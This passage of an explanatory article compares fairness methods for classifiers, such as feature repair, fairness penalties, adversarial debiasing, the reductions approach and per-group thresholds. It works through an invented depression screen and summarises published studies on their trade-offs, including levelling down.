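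Small groups also make the repair coarser, because both the original method and MathWorks's version use no more ranks than the smallest group has members. If a sample includes only 12 people from one ethnic group, full repair sorts everyone else into about 12 bands and erases the differences within each band.

### Two harmless features can reveal the group together

Repair doesn't always close the gap. In MathWorks's own example, a classifier predicts high incomes from five census features, such as age and education. Full repair by race raises the disparate impact ratio compared with white people from 0.42 to 0.93 for American Indians, but only from 0.61 to 0.67 for Black people, well short of 0.8.

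One possible reason is that the method repairs each feature separately. Suppose a questionnaire asks 100 women and 100 men whether they sleep badly and whether they have lost their appetite. The two answers always agree for women and always differ for men.

| Sleeps badly / lost appetite | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Yes / yes | 50 | 0 |
| Yes / no | 0 | 50 |
| No / yes | 0 | 50 |
| No / no | 50 | 0 |

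Suppose half of each sex sleeps badly and half of each sex has lost their appetite, but women have either both symptoms or neither, while men have exactly one. Each feature already has the same distribution in both groups, so the repair changes nothing. Yet the two answers together identify every person's sex, with a balanced error rate of 0. A classifier can produce a disparate impact without using this pattern to infer sex. A simple rule that flags people with both symptoms would flag half of the women and none of the men.

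Feldman and colleagues prove that repaired data hide the group, but only for a single feature. They extend the method to several features by repairing each one individually, and the proof does not carry over because correlations between features can still reveal the group. Correlations between symptoms, habits and blood tests can easily differ between groups, and a dataset with 100 features has 4,950 pairs. A repaired dataset therefore needs another check of how well a program can guess the group from all the features together.

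### Repairing the features together

The obvious remedy is to match the joint distribution, meaning how often each combination of values occurs, instead of each feature alone. The usual tool is optimal transport, a branch of mathematics for finding how to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement, which depends on how many people move and how far. For a single numerical feature, the best plan matches people by rank, as Feldman and colleagues do. Several features have no single ranking, so a computer has to search for the plan.

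In the questionnaire example, one such plan makes each of the four combinations equally common in both sexes. It changes one answer for 25 of the 50 women who said yes twice, 25 of the 50 women who said no twice, and half of the men in each of their two combinations. Sex can then no longer be predicted from the answers. But half of the people now have a recorded answer they never gave. Since the 50 women who said yes twice are identical in the data, the 25 to change can only be chosen at random, so two patients with the same sex and the same symptoms could get different results.

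Joint repair also needs more data, because the number of possible combinations of feature values grows quickly with the number of features, and a small group will have few or no members in most of them. *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware data Repair using Optimal Transport* (2024) addresses this scarcity of some groups in the training data.

*Repairing without Retraining* (2019) starts from a trained classifier that performs worse for one group and searches for a change in that group's feature distribution that would close the gap, rather than trying to make all groups look alike. A preprocessor then adjusts the features of people in that group before they reach the classifier. This method can target measures other than demographic parity and suits a hospital that can't retrain its model, although the hospital still needs to know each patient's group.

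Repairing the classifier's score instead of its features is a simpler way to avoid the problem of combinations. The score is a single number, so matching ranks is enough to flag equal shares of each group at any threshold. This amounts to giving each group its own threshold, and it leaves the features intact.

Disparate impact removal has been rare in health research. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies, most of them about racial and ethnic bias. Only one used disparate impact removal, while nine used resampling or reweighting. The review's search ended in November 2022, before Dang and colleagues applied the method to depression data.

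## What can be changed during training itself?

In-processing methods change what the classifier minimises as it learns. They can therefore respond to its errors, unlike reweighting and disparate impact removal, which finish before training starts. They need a group label for every person in the training data but not for a new patient, which makes them attractive to a clinic that doesn't record ethnicity or can't use it in decisions.

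### Penalising the difference between groups

The simplest method adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

total loss = L + λ × |L_women − L_men|

L is the average loss over everyone, L_women and L_men are the averages within each group, and λ sets how much the difference counts. With more than two groups, Junias and colleagues penalise the largest difference between any two.

This version is meant to equalize overall accuracy, which can be the wrong goal. The invented depression screen misclassifies 21% of women and 14% of men. If the loss is also higher for women, the penalty gives their errors more weight, even though the screen misses depression more often in men.

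Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, avoid this by comparing the groups' losses separately for each label. They show that the average loss among people who have the condition approximates −log(TPR), so similar losses should mean similar TPRs. The approximation is rough because the loss depends on the exact scores, while the TPR depends only on which side of the threshold they fall.

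They also show that their penalty is a form of reweighting. Depressed men are 4% of the invented sample, so their average loss has a weight of 0.04 in the ordinary loss. As long as depressed men have a higher average loss than depressed women, the penalty raises the men's weight to 0.04 + λ and lowers the women's from 0.12 to 0.12 − λ. At λ = 0.02, each depressed man counts 1.5 times and each depressed woman 0.83 times. If the women's average loss becomes higher, the adjustment reverses.

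By the same arithmetic, the weight for depressed women is negative if λ is above 0.12, and training can then reduce the total loss by giving them worse scores. This is levelling down, which means closing a gap by making results worse for the better-served group without improving them for the other.

A classifier can also satisfy a penalty by flagging nearly everyone:

| | Original screen | Flags nearly everyone |
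|---|---|---|
| Depressed women flagged | 90 of 120 | 118 of 120 |
| Depressed men flagged | 20 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Healthy women flagged | 96 of 480 | 456 of 480 |
| Healthy men flagged | 36 of 360 | 342 of 360 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Difference in FPR | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Balanced accuracy, women / men | 0.775 / 0.70 | 0.52 / 0.51 |

The second screen almost perfectly satisfies equal opportunity, equalized odds and demographic parity, but it sends 955 of 1,000 people for follow-up. Only the ordinary loss penalizes this outcome, and a large λ can outweigh it.

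A penalty's exact formula also matters. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) tested an "equalized odds penalty" that, as printed, divides each group's missed cases by everyone in the group instead of by the people who have the condition. The invented screen misses 30 of 600 women and 20 of 400 men, which is 5% of each group, so that part of the penalty would be zero even though the screen misses half of the depressed men and a quarter of the depressed women.

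### Training for the worst-off group

Worst-group loss, also known as group distributionally robust optimisation, drops the average and minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

minimise max(L₁, L₂, …, L_k)

Training to minimize the worst-served group's loss doesn't encourage levelling down, because making the better-served group worse doesn't reduce that loss. It may still allow levelling down, because the better-served group's loss can rise to the same level without raising the loss being minimized.

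The result depends on how the developer defines the groups. With only "women" and "men", the method would again favour women on the invented screen. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) treat each combination of attribute and label as a group. The method would then probably prioritise depressed men, since the screen misclassifies half of them. Flagging nearly everyone would no longer work, because the loss among healthy people would be very large.

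Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm gives each group a weight and updates it throughout training. Each update multiplies the weight by exp(η × the group's loss), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. With η = 1, two groups with equal weights and losses of 0.6 and 0.4 would move to weights of 0.55 and 0.45. For simple models such as logistic regression, they prove that some fixed set of weights would lead to the same classifier, but finding those weights requires solving the original problem. For neural networks, such weights may not exist.

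Training with worst-group loss fails when a network is large enough to fit every training case, because every group's loss is then close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. After full training with worst-group loss, accuracy in the worst group was 99.0% on the training data but 66.4% on new data, hardly better than the 65.7% from ordinary training. Stopping before the model had fitted every case raised worst-group accuracy on new data to 77.7%. Average accuracy was then 81.4%, compared with 82.8% for ordinary training with early stopping.

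Fixed weights that made all groups count equally achieved only 64.8% in the worst group on this task, but came within six points of training on worst-group loss on two image tasks. The advantage of worst-group loss over simple reweighting therefore varies a lot. If depression is harder to detect in men, training on worst-group loss would keep concentrating on depressed men with little to gain, while results for everyone else got worse.

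### Training against a second model

Adversarial debiasing trains two models together. The first predicts the label, and the second, called the adversary, predicts the person's group from the first model's score or from its internal representation, the numbers it computes on the way to a score. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022), in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, give the objective as

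min over the classifier, max over the adversary: L(label) − λ × L(group)

The adversary learns to predict the group from the classifier's score or representation by reducing its loss, L(group), while the classifier learns to reduce L(label) and increase L(group). If even the best possible adversary can do no better than chance, the score or representation contains no information about the group. Developers discard the adversary after training.

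The adversary's inputs determine which fairness measure the method targets. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) give the adversary only the score when the goal is demographic parity, and both the score and the true label when the goal is equalized odds. For equal opportunity, they suggest training it only on people with the positive label. Han and colleagues point out that most debiasing work on language is motivated by equal opportunity, but the standard adversary isn't given the label, so the method targets demographic parity instead. They therefore add the label to the adversary's inputs.

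Zhang and colleagues tested the equalized odds version on the census task of predicting high incomes. Accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the gap in FNR between women and men shrank from 8.2 to 1.1 percentage points. But the classifier still missed 263 of 590 high-earning women, down from 265, while the number of high-earning men it missed rose from 1,194 to 1,416 of 3,256. The gap therefore shrank almost entirely because the classifier did worse on men. In a medical screen, the same change would mean 222 more missed cases among men and only two fewer among women.

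Adversarial training is also difficult. Zhang and colleagues call it "hard to get right and often touchy". Their models at first ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, and they had to strengthen the adversary's influence gradually and shrink the training steps. When Han and colleagues trained a standard adversarial model on tweets five times, its accuracy averaged 68% with a standard deviation of 10 points.

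A classifier's representations may still contain information about a protected attribute even when the adversary can no longer predict it. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a classifier to predict the sentiment of tweets while an adversary predicted the writer's race, which had been inferred partly from dialect. The adversary's accuracy dropped to 49.0%, about the same as guessing at random. A new model with the same design, trained afterwards on the classifier's finished representations, reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets that the classifier had never seen. The classifier had learned to defeat one particular adversary without removing all the information about race.

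This doesn't prove that its predictions were unfair, since a classifier may not use everything in its representation. But checking that an adversary performs at chance can't replace measuring each group's error rates.

### Raising the price of a gap

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, offer a method that works with any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples, including decision trees. It is called exponentiated gradient, after the rule for updating prices in step 3. For equal opportunity, it works as follows:

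1. State the constraint. Each group's TPR must be within a tolerance, say 0.02, of the overall TPR. On the invented screen, the overall TPR is 110 / 160, or 0.69, and the men's is 0.19 below it.
2. Put a price on violations. The quantity to minimise is the error rate plus the sum of price × (violation − tolerance) over all constraints. At first, the prices for being too high and too low are equal and cancel out, so the first round is ordinary training.
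3. Raise the price of violations. Multiply each price by exp(η × (violation − tolerance)), so that the price of the worst violation grows fastest, and rescale to keep the total below a cap.
4. Convert the prices into weights and retrain.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until changing either the classifier or the prices would gain almost nothing.
6. Mix the classifiers from all rounds by picking one at random for each prediction.

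Step 4 is where the method becomes reweighting. If the price of the men's shortfall is λ and the other prices cancel out, Agarwal and colleagues' formulas give

weight of a depressed man = 1 + λ × (1/0.04 − 1/0.16)

weight of a depressed woman = 1 − λ/0.16

where 0.04 is the share of the sample who are depressed men and 0.16 is the share who are depressed. At a price of 0.02, depressed men count 1.375 times and depressed women 0.875 times. At 0.04, the weights are 1.75 and 0.75. Healthy people keep a weight of 1.

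This approach can produce Kamiran and Calders's weights, among others. However, they calculated theirs once from the base rates, whereas the loop adjusts its weights based on each classifier's TPRs. If the screen missed more depressed women than men, the loop would give the extra weight to women. It can also level down, because at a penalty above 0.16 the formulas relabel depressed women as healthy.

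The final mixture can satisfy a constraint that none of its members satisfies alone. Suppose that the original screen appears in two of seven rounds and a classifier with a TPR of 0.80 for men and 0.70 for women appears in the other five. The mixture's TPR is 5/7, or 0.71, for both sexes. Because the mixture picks a classifier at random for each patient, two patients with identical answers can get different results. Where that is unacceptable, Agarwal and colleagues suggest trying a grid of penalty weights and keeping the best single classifier, which is practical only with few groups.

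The exponentiated gradient method can target demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds, but not equal precision or calibration, because those depend on which people the classifier flags. It originally handled only two labels, and *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends it to more than two.

In Agarwal and colleagues' tests on four tabular datasets, their reductions method matched or beat the alternatives within statistical uncertainty. Kamiran and Calders's weights often left a substantial gap between groups. Adjusting the outputs of a finished model closed the gaps but sometimes caused more errors. AIF360 includes the reductions method and by default removes the protected attribute from the features.

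### Gaps that return on new data

All four methods measure fairness on the training data, and a small gap there may be larger on new data. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) warns developers to expect slight violations even when the new data comes from the same population. Agarwal and colleagues' theory implies that the possible violation typically shrinks with the square root of the number of people in each combination of group and label. Halving the possible violation for depressed men would take 160 of them instead of 40, however many healthy women the sample contains.

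Large neural networks are more vulnerable. Cherepanova and colleagues trained one to detect five conditions on chest X-rays. For each condition, they measured how often it ranked a sick patient above a healthy one, separately for men and women. The table shows the average gap between the sexes:

| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Penalty on difference in loss | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
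| Equalized odds penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Worst-group loss | 0.052 | 0.008 | 0.049 |

They concluded that a penalty can make a network less fair than ordinary training does. But the test set has only 234 images, so the gaps measured on it are very uncertain. On the roughly 45,000 validation images, the choice of method made almost no difference. The safer conclusion is that the penalties had little effect because ordinary training had already nearly closed the gap on the training data, leaving little to correct. The one penalty that narrowed the test gap between the sexes also widened gaps between age groups.

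In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025), Laakom, Chen and colleagues found the same problem with smaller samples, using the COMPAS data on criminal defendants. The gap in positive predictions between men and women was larger on new data than on the training data, especially when there were few training examples. With some fairness penalties, this increase was twice as large as with ordinary training. Their theory also links the increase to unequal group sizes.

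Early stopping helped Sagawa and colleagues, but no remedy is reliable. Cherepanova and colleagues also applied the penalties to held-out images instead of the training images, and the test gaps were still larger than with ordinary training. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) proposes retraining only the final layer for fairness. Whichever method developers choose, they need to check the gap on people whose data was not used for training or for choosing λ.

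### When to intervene during training

In-processing makes the most sense when the developer controls training, the classifier can't use a new patient's group, and every combination of group and label has enough people to check the result. Unlike Kamiran and Calders's weights or disparate impact removal, it can also aim directly at equal true positive rates (TPRs). Changing the data is more practical when several teams will train different models on the same records or can't alter their training software. For a finished model, changing the outputs is the obvious choice.

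Health researchers mostly choose in-processing. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clinical AI Fairness*, found 163 papers that tried to reduce bias. Of these, 74% used in-processing, 27% pre-processing and 9% post-processing, with some using more than one. In-processing may be popular partly because researchers usually train their own models.

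## How do separate decision thresholds for each group work, and what do they cost?

Threshold adaptation gives one or more groups their own decision threshold and leaves the model unchanged. In the invented depression screen, lowering the threshold for men is enough to match the women's error rates. The screen then flags 30 depressed men and 72 healthy men, and nothing changes for women. But precision for men falls to 29%, because only 10 of the 46 extra men who get a follow-up are depressed.

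### Finding the thresholds

Hardt and colleagues derived the general method from ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curves. Each curve plots one group's FPR on the horizontal axis and its TPR on the vertical axis at every possible threshold. At a very high threshold, the classifier flags nobody, and the point is in the bottom left corner. Lowering the threshold moves the point up and to the right until the classifier flags everyone. The better the score separates sick people from healthy ones, the closer the curve comes to the top left corner, where the classifier finds every case without a false alarm.

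Equal opportunity means choosing a point at the same height on each group's ROC curve, so that both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR). If the curves have no jumps, one fixed threshold per group is always enough to do this. Many pairs of thresholds qualify, since the shared TPR could be 0.60, 0.75 or 0.90. The developer therefore has to specify how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, and a simple search then finds the pair with the lowest weighted total of these errors.

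Equalized odds is harder because both groups must be at the same point, and the curves may meet only in the corners. The men's curve in the running example happens to pass through the women's point. Suppose instead that depression is harder to detect in men, so that finding 30 of the 40 cases means flagging 108 healthy men, an FPR of 0.30. Women have an FPR of 0.20 at the same TPR, and no threshold for men can match that. The only way to equalise both rates at this TPR is to make the screen worse for women, by using two thresholds and a random choice between them:

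| Women's scores | Depressed | Healthy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the upper threshold | 60 | 24 | Always flag |
| Between the thresholds | 48 | 192 | Flag with probability 5/8 |
| Below the lower threshold | 12 | 264 | Never flag |

On average, the screen still finds 90 depressed women (60 plus 5/8 of 48), but it now flags 144 healthy women instead of 96, and the 48 extra false alarms help nobody. Hardt and colleagues accept that equalized odds limits every group to the accuracy of the worst-served one. They see an advantage in this because a company that loses money as a result has a reason to improve its predictions for that group. The argument is weaker for a clinic, where patients bear much of the harm from wrong predictions.

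"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" compares a lender's profit under each fairness criterion, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 with race as the protected attribute. The lender would earn the most by setting a separate profit-maximising threshold for each race. A single threshold for everyone kept 99.3% of that profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%.

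The procedure needs a sample of people with known scores, groups and true labels to set the thresholds, and then only the score and group of each new patient. If a vendor supplies flags without scores, Hardt and colleagues' method still works, but it has to change flags at random. To find 30 depressed men, the clinic would have to flag a random half of the men the screen had cleared. That would leave 198 healthy men flagged, compared with 72 if the clinic had the scores.

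The right threshold is also uncertain because the sample includes only 40 depressed men. If a threshold correctly flags 30 of them, the 95% interval for its true TPR is roughly 0.62 to 0.88.

### Three variants

*Population sensitivity-guided threshold adjustment* (PSTA) is Dang and colleagues' own method, designed for depression screening. It works in three steps:

1. Calculate the TPR of the whole population on the training data, using the standard threshold of 0.5.
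2. For each disadvantaged group, lower the threshold until its TPR matches that of the whole population.
3. Leave the threshold at 0.5 for everyone else.

The invented screen finds 110 of 160 depressed people, a TPR of 0.69. PSTA would therefore lower the men's threshold until the screen found 28 of the 40 depressed men. This leaves a TPR gap of 0.05 between men and women, because PSTA targets the population's TPR, not the women's. Unlike Hardt and colleagues' method, PSTA never makes the screen miss more people in the better-served group, at least on the data used to set the thresholds.

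Separate thresholds raise the FPR in the disadvantaged group. Dang and colleagues want it to stay close to the population's FPR, and they recommend PSTA for primary care, where they consider false alarms the lesser harm. For specialist care they prefer reweighting or disparate impact removal, which in their tests also reduced false alarms in the better-served group. PSTA performed best in 18 of their 32 comparisons, but they warn that a good threshold is hard to find for a small group.

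Reject-option classification changes only the uncertain cases. If the uncertain range is 0.4 to 0.6, people in that range get the favourable result if they belong to the disadvantaged group and the unfavourable one otherwise. If men are the disadvantaged group and a flag is the favourable result, this is the same as a threshold of 0.4 for men and 0.6 for women. The developer must decide which group is disadvantaged and which result is favourable, and a mistake about either reverses the correction.

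Calibrated equalized odds is designed to equalise one kind of error across groups while keeping the scores calibrated. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) measures errors by average scores instead of yes-or-no flags. The false negative rate becomes the average of one minus the score among people who have the condition. Calibration ties this rate to the corresponding false positive rate through the group's base rate, so one can't improve while the other gets worse.

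Suppose that the scores are calibrated and that depressed women score 0.50 on average and depressed men 0.40. The generalised false negative rates are then 0.50 and 0.60. If nobody can improve the scores for men, the only way to close the gap is to make the women's scores less informative. The method does this by giving a random share of women, α, the women's base rate of 0.20 as their score, whatever their answers. A screen that scored every woman 0.20 would have a false negative rate of 0.80, and so

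α = (0.60 − 0.50) / (0.80 − 0.50) = 1/3

A third of women would thus get a score that doesn't depend on their answers. At any threshold above 0.20, the screen would flag none of these women, and the number of depressed women it finds would fall from 90 to about 60, with no increase in the number of depressed men it finds.

Pleiss and colleagues proved that no other method can meet both conditions with fewer errors, and they treat this as an argument against combining them. They object that the method makes one group strictly worse off and chooses at random who in that group loses. The method was impossible to apply in their test on COMPAS scores, because matching the worse-served group's false positive rate would have required scores for the other group that were worse than giving everyone in it the group's base rate. In a test on 906 people with and without heart conditions, the method did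 little harm, but only because the two age groups already had nearly equal error costs. They advise choosing either calibration or equal error rates.

### Are thresholds the best method or a poor one?

Hardt and colleagues proved that if a score is the true probability of the condition given everything known about a person, including their group, no method can satisfy equal opportunity or equalized odds with a lower expected loss than thresholds on that score. They also showed that a score close to the true probability gives a nearly optimal result. The dispute is about real classifiers, whose scores may be far from the true probability.

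Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed a case in which adjusting a finished model fails completely. Half of all people have a condition. A person's group predicts whether they have it with 90% accuracy, and a symptom predicts it with 80% accuracy. The symptom is equally common in both groups among people who have the condition, and also among people who don't. A classifier trained only to make as few errors as possible will use the group and ignore the symptom. It gives everyone in a group the same answer, so any correction that achieves equalized odds has to ignore that answer and does no better than a coin toss. A classifier that used only the symptom would satisfy equalized odds and be right 80% of the time.

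The failure depends on the finished model having thrown the symptom away. A model that estimated probabilities from both facts would give these scores:

| | Has the symptom | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Group with more cases | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Group with fewer cases | 0.31 | 0.03 |

Thresholds of 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second would then flag exactly the people with the symptom, and nothing would be lost. But Woodworth and colleagues showed that the failure can return when the model is too restricted to use both facts, such as a linear model limited to a few features. They concluded that training itself has to account for fairness, and proposed constraining the training and then correcting the outputs.

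Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested how often such failures occur in practice. They trained 11,000 models on six tabular datasets of 49,000 to 2.3 million records. Five datasets came from a US census survey and one from a survey of medical spending. The models included gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees), random forests, neural networks and logistic regression, alone and with five pre-processing or in-processing methods, including exponentiated gradient.

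Cruz and Hardt argued that earlier comparisons had put group thresholds at a disadvantage. Other methods usually narrowed the gap in error rates without closing it, while researchers set thresholds to close it completely, which lowers accuracy more. The methods also started from models of different quality. Cruz and Hardt therefore "unprocessed" every model by choosing the group thresholds that made it as accurate as possible, without regard to fairness. This showed how good the model's underlying scores were. They then took the model that was most accurate after this step and adjusted its thresholds to produce each size of gap.

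On every dataset, this single model matched or beat all the others at every size of gap, within the margin of error. Finding the thresholds was also much faster, usually taking seconds, while exponentiated gradient took 10 to 100 times as long as training an ordinary model.

This is strong evidence for thresholds on large tables, but it has limits that matter for a clinic. On three of the five census datasets, the most accurate model had gone through a fairness method, so such methods can still produce better scores. Cruz and Hardt didn't test Kamiran and Calders's reweighting or disparate impact removal. The margins of error were widest on the medical survey, the smallest dataset. Cruz and Hardt also suggest that thresholds do well on tables because gradient boosting gets close to the true probabilities there. They didn't test text or images, so the result may not hold for a classifier that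 detects toxic comments.

The two results are compatible. Thresholds can only use information in the score, so they work well when the score is good and badly when the model has discarded information about differences within a group. A clinic that has only a vendor's flags is much closer to Woodworth and colleagues' example than a clinic that has the scores.

### Thresholds in eight fields

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, a widely used program that follows Hardt and colleagues' approach. Two of the eight evaluations use the same law school data, so there are seven independent sources. The table shows the gap in flagging rates between the most and least flagged groups, before and after applying the program with demographic parity as the target. A dash marks a combination Narla didn't test.

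| Task | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.545 → 0.714 | 0.568 → 0.714 | 0.857 → 0.571 |
| Income | 0.301 → 0.348 | 0.290 → 0.193 | 0.302 → 0.373 |
| Law school | 0.329 → 0.011 | – | 0.351 → 0.030 |
| Law school, second evaluation | 0.329 → 0.010 | 0.336 → 0.012 | 0.342 → 0.014 |
| Consumer loans | 0.018 → 0.019 | – | 0.024 → 0.018 |
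| Agricultural loans | 0.005 → 0.016 | – | 0.009 → 0.031 |
| Use of medical services | 0.069 → 0.013 | 0.089 → 0.253 | 0.092 → 0.013 |
| School mathematics | 0.212 → 0.010 | 0.235 → 0.363 | 0.237 → 0.215 |

The program narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap had been above 0.2, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where it had been below 0.05. Narla therefore suggests measuring the gap first and leaving alone models that are already nearly fair.

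All five failures among the large gaps look like problems of measurement or set-up, and four depended on tiny groups. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and a single decision can greatly change the flag rate of a group that small. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data, the gap narrowed in all six COMPAS and income cases.

The fifth failure was the random forest on school mathematics. A random forest fits its training data almost perfectly, so its scores on those data are a poor guide to its scores on new people. Thresholds chosen on the training data raised the gap from 0.235 to 0.363, but when Narla chose them on held-out data, the gap fell to 0.007. For the random forest on medical services, the gap rose to 0.253 with the first method and fell to 0.037 with the second. PSTA may have the same problem, since it also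 sets its thresholds on training data.

The evidence that separate thresholds harm nearly fair models is weaker. It comes from two loan datasets, and one of the three increases was only 0.001. These models also looked fair partly because they flagged almost nobody. The gradient boosting model for agricultural loans predicted default for about 2% of businesses, so the difference between groups could hardly be large, even though the model flagged partnerships only 0.65 times as often as corporations. After the adjustment, it flagged 16% to 19% of businesses of each type, and the ratio of partnerships to corporations rose to 1.04.

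On consumer loans, the same model had flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as the richest. The adjustment brought the ratio to 0.97 by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, twice the true rate. Part of this rise was unrelated to fairness, because the program also maximised balanced accuracy while the original models used the standard threshold. This difference also affects the accuracy losses, which were between 7 and 13 percentage points for medical services. The medical services data come from a survey, so the study has no evidence from clinical records.

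### When a vendor controls the model

In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied a Canadian college that buys software to predict which new students will fail to complete their programme. Advisors contact the students it flags. The college can't change the model, and many hospitals are in the same position. The researchers built a replica from 168,550 student records, treated it as closed, and applied six methods to its outputs. They tested the results on 42,138 students whose records they had not used for training or adjustment.

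The table compares domestic and international students. "Missed" is the share of unsuccessful students who were not flagged, and "wrongly flagged" is the share of successful students who were.

| Method | Missed, domestic | Missed, international | Wrongly flagged, domestic | Wrongly flagged, international |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (calibrated scores) | 43.8% | 56.3% | 7.9% | 1.9% |
| One tuned threshold for all | 49.9% | 56.4% | 5.2% | 1.9% |
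| Separate model of the scores per group | 43.8% | 56.3% | 7.9% | 1.9% |
| Reject option | 38.4% | 58.2% | 11.7% | 1.7% |
| Changing predictions with high "bias scores" | 43.8% | 55.1% | 7.9% | 2.2% |
| Correcting individual predictions | 43.8% | 77.3% | 7.9% | 1.0% |
| Group thresholds that flag about half of each group | 16.4% | 8.7% | 37.1% | 50.0% |

Two methods made the system miss more international students, the group it already missed most often. Both implementations treated the smaller group as disadvantaged and a prediction of success as the favourable result, so they removed flags from international students. But if a flag leads to help, the flag is the favourable result. Reversing that one setting would have made the reject option add international students to the advisors' lists.

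McConvey and colleagues tried a different correction that treated domestic students as the disadvantaged group, because the system predicted success for them less often. The gap in predictions of success fell from 16.1 to 8.6 percentage points, but the share of unsuccessful domestic students whom the system missed rose to 49.9%. Neither rule for choosing the disadvantaged group is based on which students need more help.

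When McConvey and colleagues applied the method based on bias scores to gender, it almost closed a gap of 3.5 points between successful men and women by predicting success for nearly everyone. The share of unsuccessful women whom the system missed rose from 56% to 84%, and the share of unsuccessful men from 41% to 73%. They call this "fairness theatre", because the measure on the college's dashboard improves while the students who need help become harder to find.

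The study is a poor test of group thresholds in general, although it is a good test of careless post-processing. None of the six methods set thresholds to find the same share of struggling students in each group. The only method that set a separate threshold for each group aimed to flag half of all students, far more than the 8% to 25% that the researchers consider realistic for advisors. The replica of the vendor's model may also make different errors from the original.

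### Levelling down

Changing one group's threshold can close the equal opportunity gap on the invented screen in two ways. Lowering the threshold for men lets the screen find 10 more depressed men. Raising it for women makes the screen miss 30 more depressed women, so it finds only 60 of the 120. The gap is zero in both cases, so readers of a report that gives only the gap can't tell whether detection improved for men or got worse for women (levelling down).

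Allowing thresholds to move only downwards, as PSTA does, avoids levelling down as long as someone can see the extra patients. The original screen flags 242 people, and the version with a lower threshold for men flags 288. If the clinic has only 242 appointments, it must raise the threshold for somebody, and some depressed women will probably lose their place. A clinic can avoid levelling down by paying for more follow-up or buying a better test, but not by moving thresholds alone. Hardt and colleagues recommend adjusting outputs only when better features and more data are no longer an option.

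### Should the balance of benefit and harm differ by group?

A more basic objection is that a clinical threshold already has a meaning. It is the risk at which the benefit of a follow-up begins to outweigh its harm. Cruz and Hardt include a proof that for calibrated scores the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

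The formula does not depend on the group, so if a false alarm counts as a loss of 3 units and a missed case as a loss of 7, the best threshold is 0.30 for both men and women.

Suppose the invented screen has calibrated scores and uses this threshold. Lowering the threshold for men finds 10 more cases, a benefit of 70 units, but causes 36 more false alarms, a harm of 108 units. By the clinic's own valuation, the change does men more harm than good. On this view, the lower TPR for men is not a sign of unfair treatment. Fewer men are at high risk, so a larger share of depressed men score below a threshold that is right for everyone.

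This objection is convincing when its assumptions hold, but they often don't. If men under-report depression, a recorded risk of 20% may be a true risk of 30%, and a lower threshold for men then corrects the error. A lower threshold also works if the model underestimates men's risk for any other reason, though recalibrating the scores would be more direct. Errors may also do more harm in one group, for instance if untreated depression is more dangerous there. That would justify different thresholds, but those thresholds would equalise the TPRs only by coincidence.

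Someone may still think that equal detection is worth some loss of overall benefit, in which case the clinic should know how much benefit would be lost, here 38 units. Before changing a threshold to close a gap, it makes sense to check calibration in each group against a reliable diagnosis, because calibration determines whether the change helps the patients it is meant for.

### People with equal scores get different results

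With separate thresholds, a man with a score of 0.25 may get a follow-up while a woman with the same score doesn't. If the scores are equally well calibrated for both sexes, the two have the same risk and are treated differently only because of their sex. If they aren't, equal scores don't mean equal risk, and a single threshold would also treat people with the same risk differently.

Random thresholds also create unequal treatment within each group. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using credit scores. Under one solution that satisfies equalized odds, white applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both have a 50% chance of a loan, although the applicant with 25 is 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant with 24.5 has no chance, though they are only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25. Small and colleagues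 replace the fixed probability with a smooth curve, so that the chance of a loan rises steadily with the score while the group error rates remain equal.

The curve removes the sudden jumps, but some decisions are still random, which would be hard to explain to a patient. Equal opportunity avoids this problem because it needs only one fixed threshold per group. Tolerating a small gap between groups can also avoid it. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, allowing error rates to differ by up to 0.05 made random choices unnecessary.

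### What the law allows

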